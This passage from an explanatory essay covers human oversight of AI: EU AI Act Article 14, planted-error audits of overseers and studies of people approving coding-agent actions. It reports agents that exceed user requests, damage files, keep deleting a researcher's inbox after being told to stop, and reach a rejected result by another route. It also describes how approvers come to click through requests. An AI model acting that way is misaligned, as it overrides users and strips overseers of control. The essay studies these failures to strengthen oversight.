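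The best division of work between people and AI also depends on how good the AI is. The participants used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When Agarwal and colleagues redid the calculation in 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement gave people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements. Even so, people improved only negligibly on what the AI could do alone.

### What Article 14 requires, and Green's objection

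European law will require some AI systems to have human overseers, whether or not the overseers improve accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to decide in any situation not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely.

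The article gives objectors the most power in remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The system's user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so one refusal is enough to stop the action. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

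None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems in use before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

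Article 14 covers what a system must let people do, but not how an employer must treat someone who does it. Under a target like NaviHealth's, employees could still override the system, but doing so would be risky for them.

Green has a more basic objection, that requiring human oversight can legitimise algorithms governments shouldn't be using. Many policies treat an algorithm as acceptable if a human reviews its decisions. For example, EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition if a person reviews high-impact decisions. An agency can therefore add a reviewer to a faulty algorithm instead of fixing or abandoning it, even if the reviewer can't catch the errors.

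The best argument against removing the human is that people sometimes catch errors. Allegheny's screeners closed more of the reports that the tool had labelled by mistake, about one judge in ten did better than the bail algorithm, and Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers added 1.6 points. Decisions about people's lives may also need someone who can consider individual circumstances, as Green accepts.

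But this reply supports oversight only where someone has shown that it works, and the fact-checkers contributed almost nothing when the model was better. The reply is also compatible with Green's proposal, which keeps human oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that overseers can do what the agency expects of them, and win public approval. Adding an overseer wouldn't make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights.

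### Checking with planted errors

An employer can test its overseers by planting outputs it knows are wrong and counting how many they object to. This avoids the main weakness of override counts, which is that they can improve while more errors get through. Someone must remove each planted output before it can do harm.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether nurses object less after it starts requiring a doctor's consent for overrides. It plants errors before and after the change and wants to be able to detect a fall in objections from 60% to 40%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the number of planted errors needed in each period is

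$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.40 and p̄ is their average, 0.50. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. Putting in the numbers gives

$$n = \frac{(1.386 + 0.583)^2}{0.04} = \frac{3.877}{0.04} \approx 97.$$

If planted errors make up 2% of the outputs nurses see, each period needs about 4,850 outputs to include 97 planted errors. Ten nurses who each handle 50 outputs a day would handle that many in about ten working days. Detecting a smaller fall, from 60% to 50%, would take 388 planted errors per period, or about 39 working days.

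The formula treats every planted error as an independent test, but results from the same nurse are related because careful nurses catch more errors than careless ones. This matters less when the same nurses take part in both periods. If the hospital compares two different groups, such as wards with and without the consent rule, it needs more planted errors. With ten per nurse and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between nurses, it needs about 240 per group.

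The hospital should also check a sample of correct outputs. Suppose objections to planted errors fall from 58 to 39 out of 97, while objections to correct outputs fall from 10% to 4%. Discrimination, d′, stays at about 1.5, as it did for the discouraged overseer in the opening example, so the nurses can still recognise errors but have become less willing to object.

A fall in objections after the rule change could have another cause, such as a busy month. Comparison with wards that keep the old rule would show whether objections were falling anyway. Nurses who know about the test may look harder for errors than usual, but hiding it from them could damage trust if they found out. A sensible compromise is to tell them that planted errors will appear during the year without saying when.

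### Approving an AI agent's actions

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a planted-error test on people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent. In each session, it replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

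Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected it about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Nobody had overruled these testers, so people can stop objecting simply because they have clicked "approve" too often. A hospital running an audit should therefore plant its errors at similar points in each shift.

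The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. The results also don't show how often they rejected safe commands, so we can't calculate how well they distinguished safe commands from unsafe ones.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to run commands. Most of those commands are probably safe, which would partly explain the high approval rate. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. People seem to object much more readily when they see a decision they can understand and change, though some of these rejections may only be requests for a different approach.

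Experienced users also supervise differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a February 2026 Anthropic study of this change. As users gained experience, the share of sessions in which they let the agent act without any approval rose from about 20% to over 40%. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced some approvals with watching the agent and stepping in, so a fall in rejected requests doesn't prove that people object less.

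Approvals often reveal little about what people think. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. Others involved approval requests that showed a command but not its effect on files.

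People without a software background who are asked about every action may block more of an AI agent's overreach than an automated reviewer does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who approved each action separately let through about 40% of the seven, while an automated reviewer let through about 46%.

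A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules were meant to protect them, but participants still let through about 60% of the actions. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed most decisions until the agent asked, and participants then approved many of the actions.

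Yan's participants caught about 60% of the unwanted actions when they judged each action, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 14% of the dangerous commands. The tasks differed in many ways, but the frequency of bad actions probably explains part of the gap. Seven of the 18 actions by Yan's agent were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted dangerous command among possibly dozens of routine ones. An audit that plants too many errors may therefore make overseers look more vigilant than they normally are.

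*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes alternatives to approving every action, including reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and letting people redirect an agent partway through a task. People would then make fewer but more meaningful decisions. Anthropic went further in August 2026 by making the automated check the default for most Claude Code subscribers. That probably stops dangerous commands more often, but it also gives people fewer chances to object.

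Agents do sometimes overrule users, but none of these studies measures how users behave afterward. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Claude Code's automated check can also refuse an action that the user wants, such as sending secrets outside the company. The user then has to leave the mode that uses the check or run the command personally.

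After a user rejects an action, an agent may reach the same result another way. A company that makes agents could look for these cases in its logs and compare them with similar cases in which the agent stopped. If users whose rejections had made no difference later rejected fewer bad actions than users whose agents had stopped, that would be direct evidence that being overruled by an AI system discourages people from objecting.
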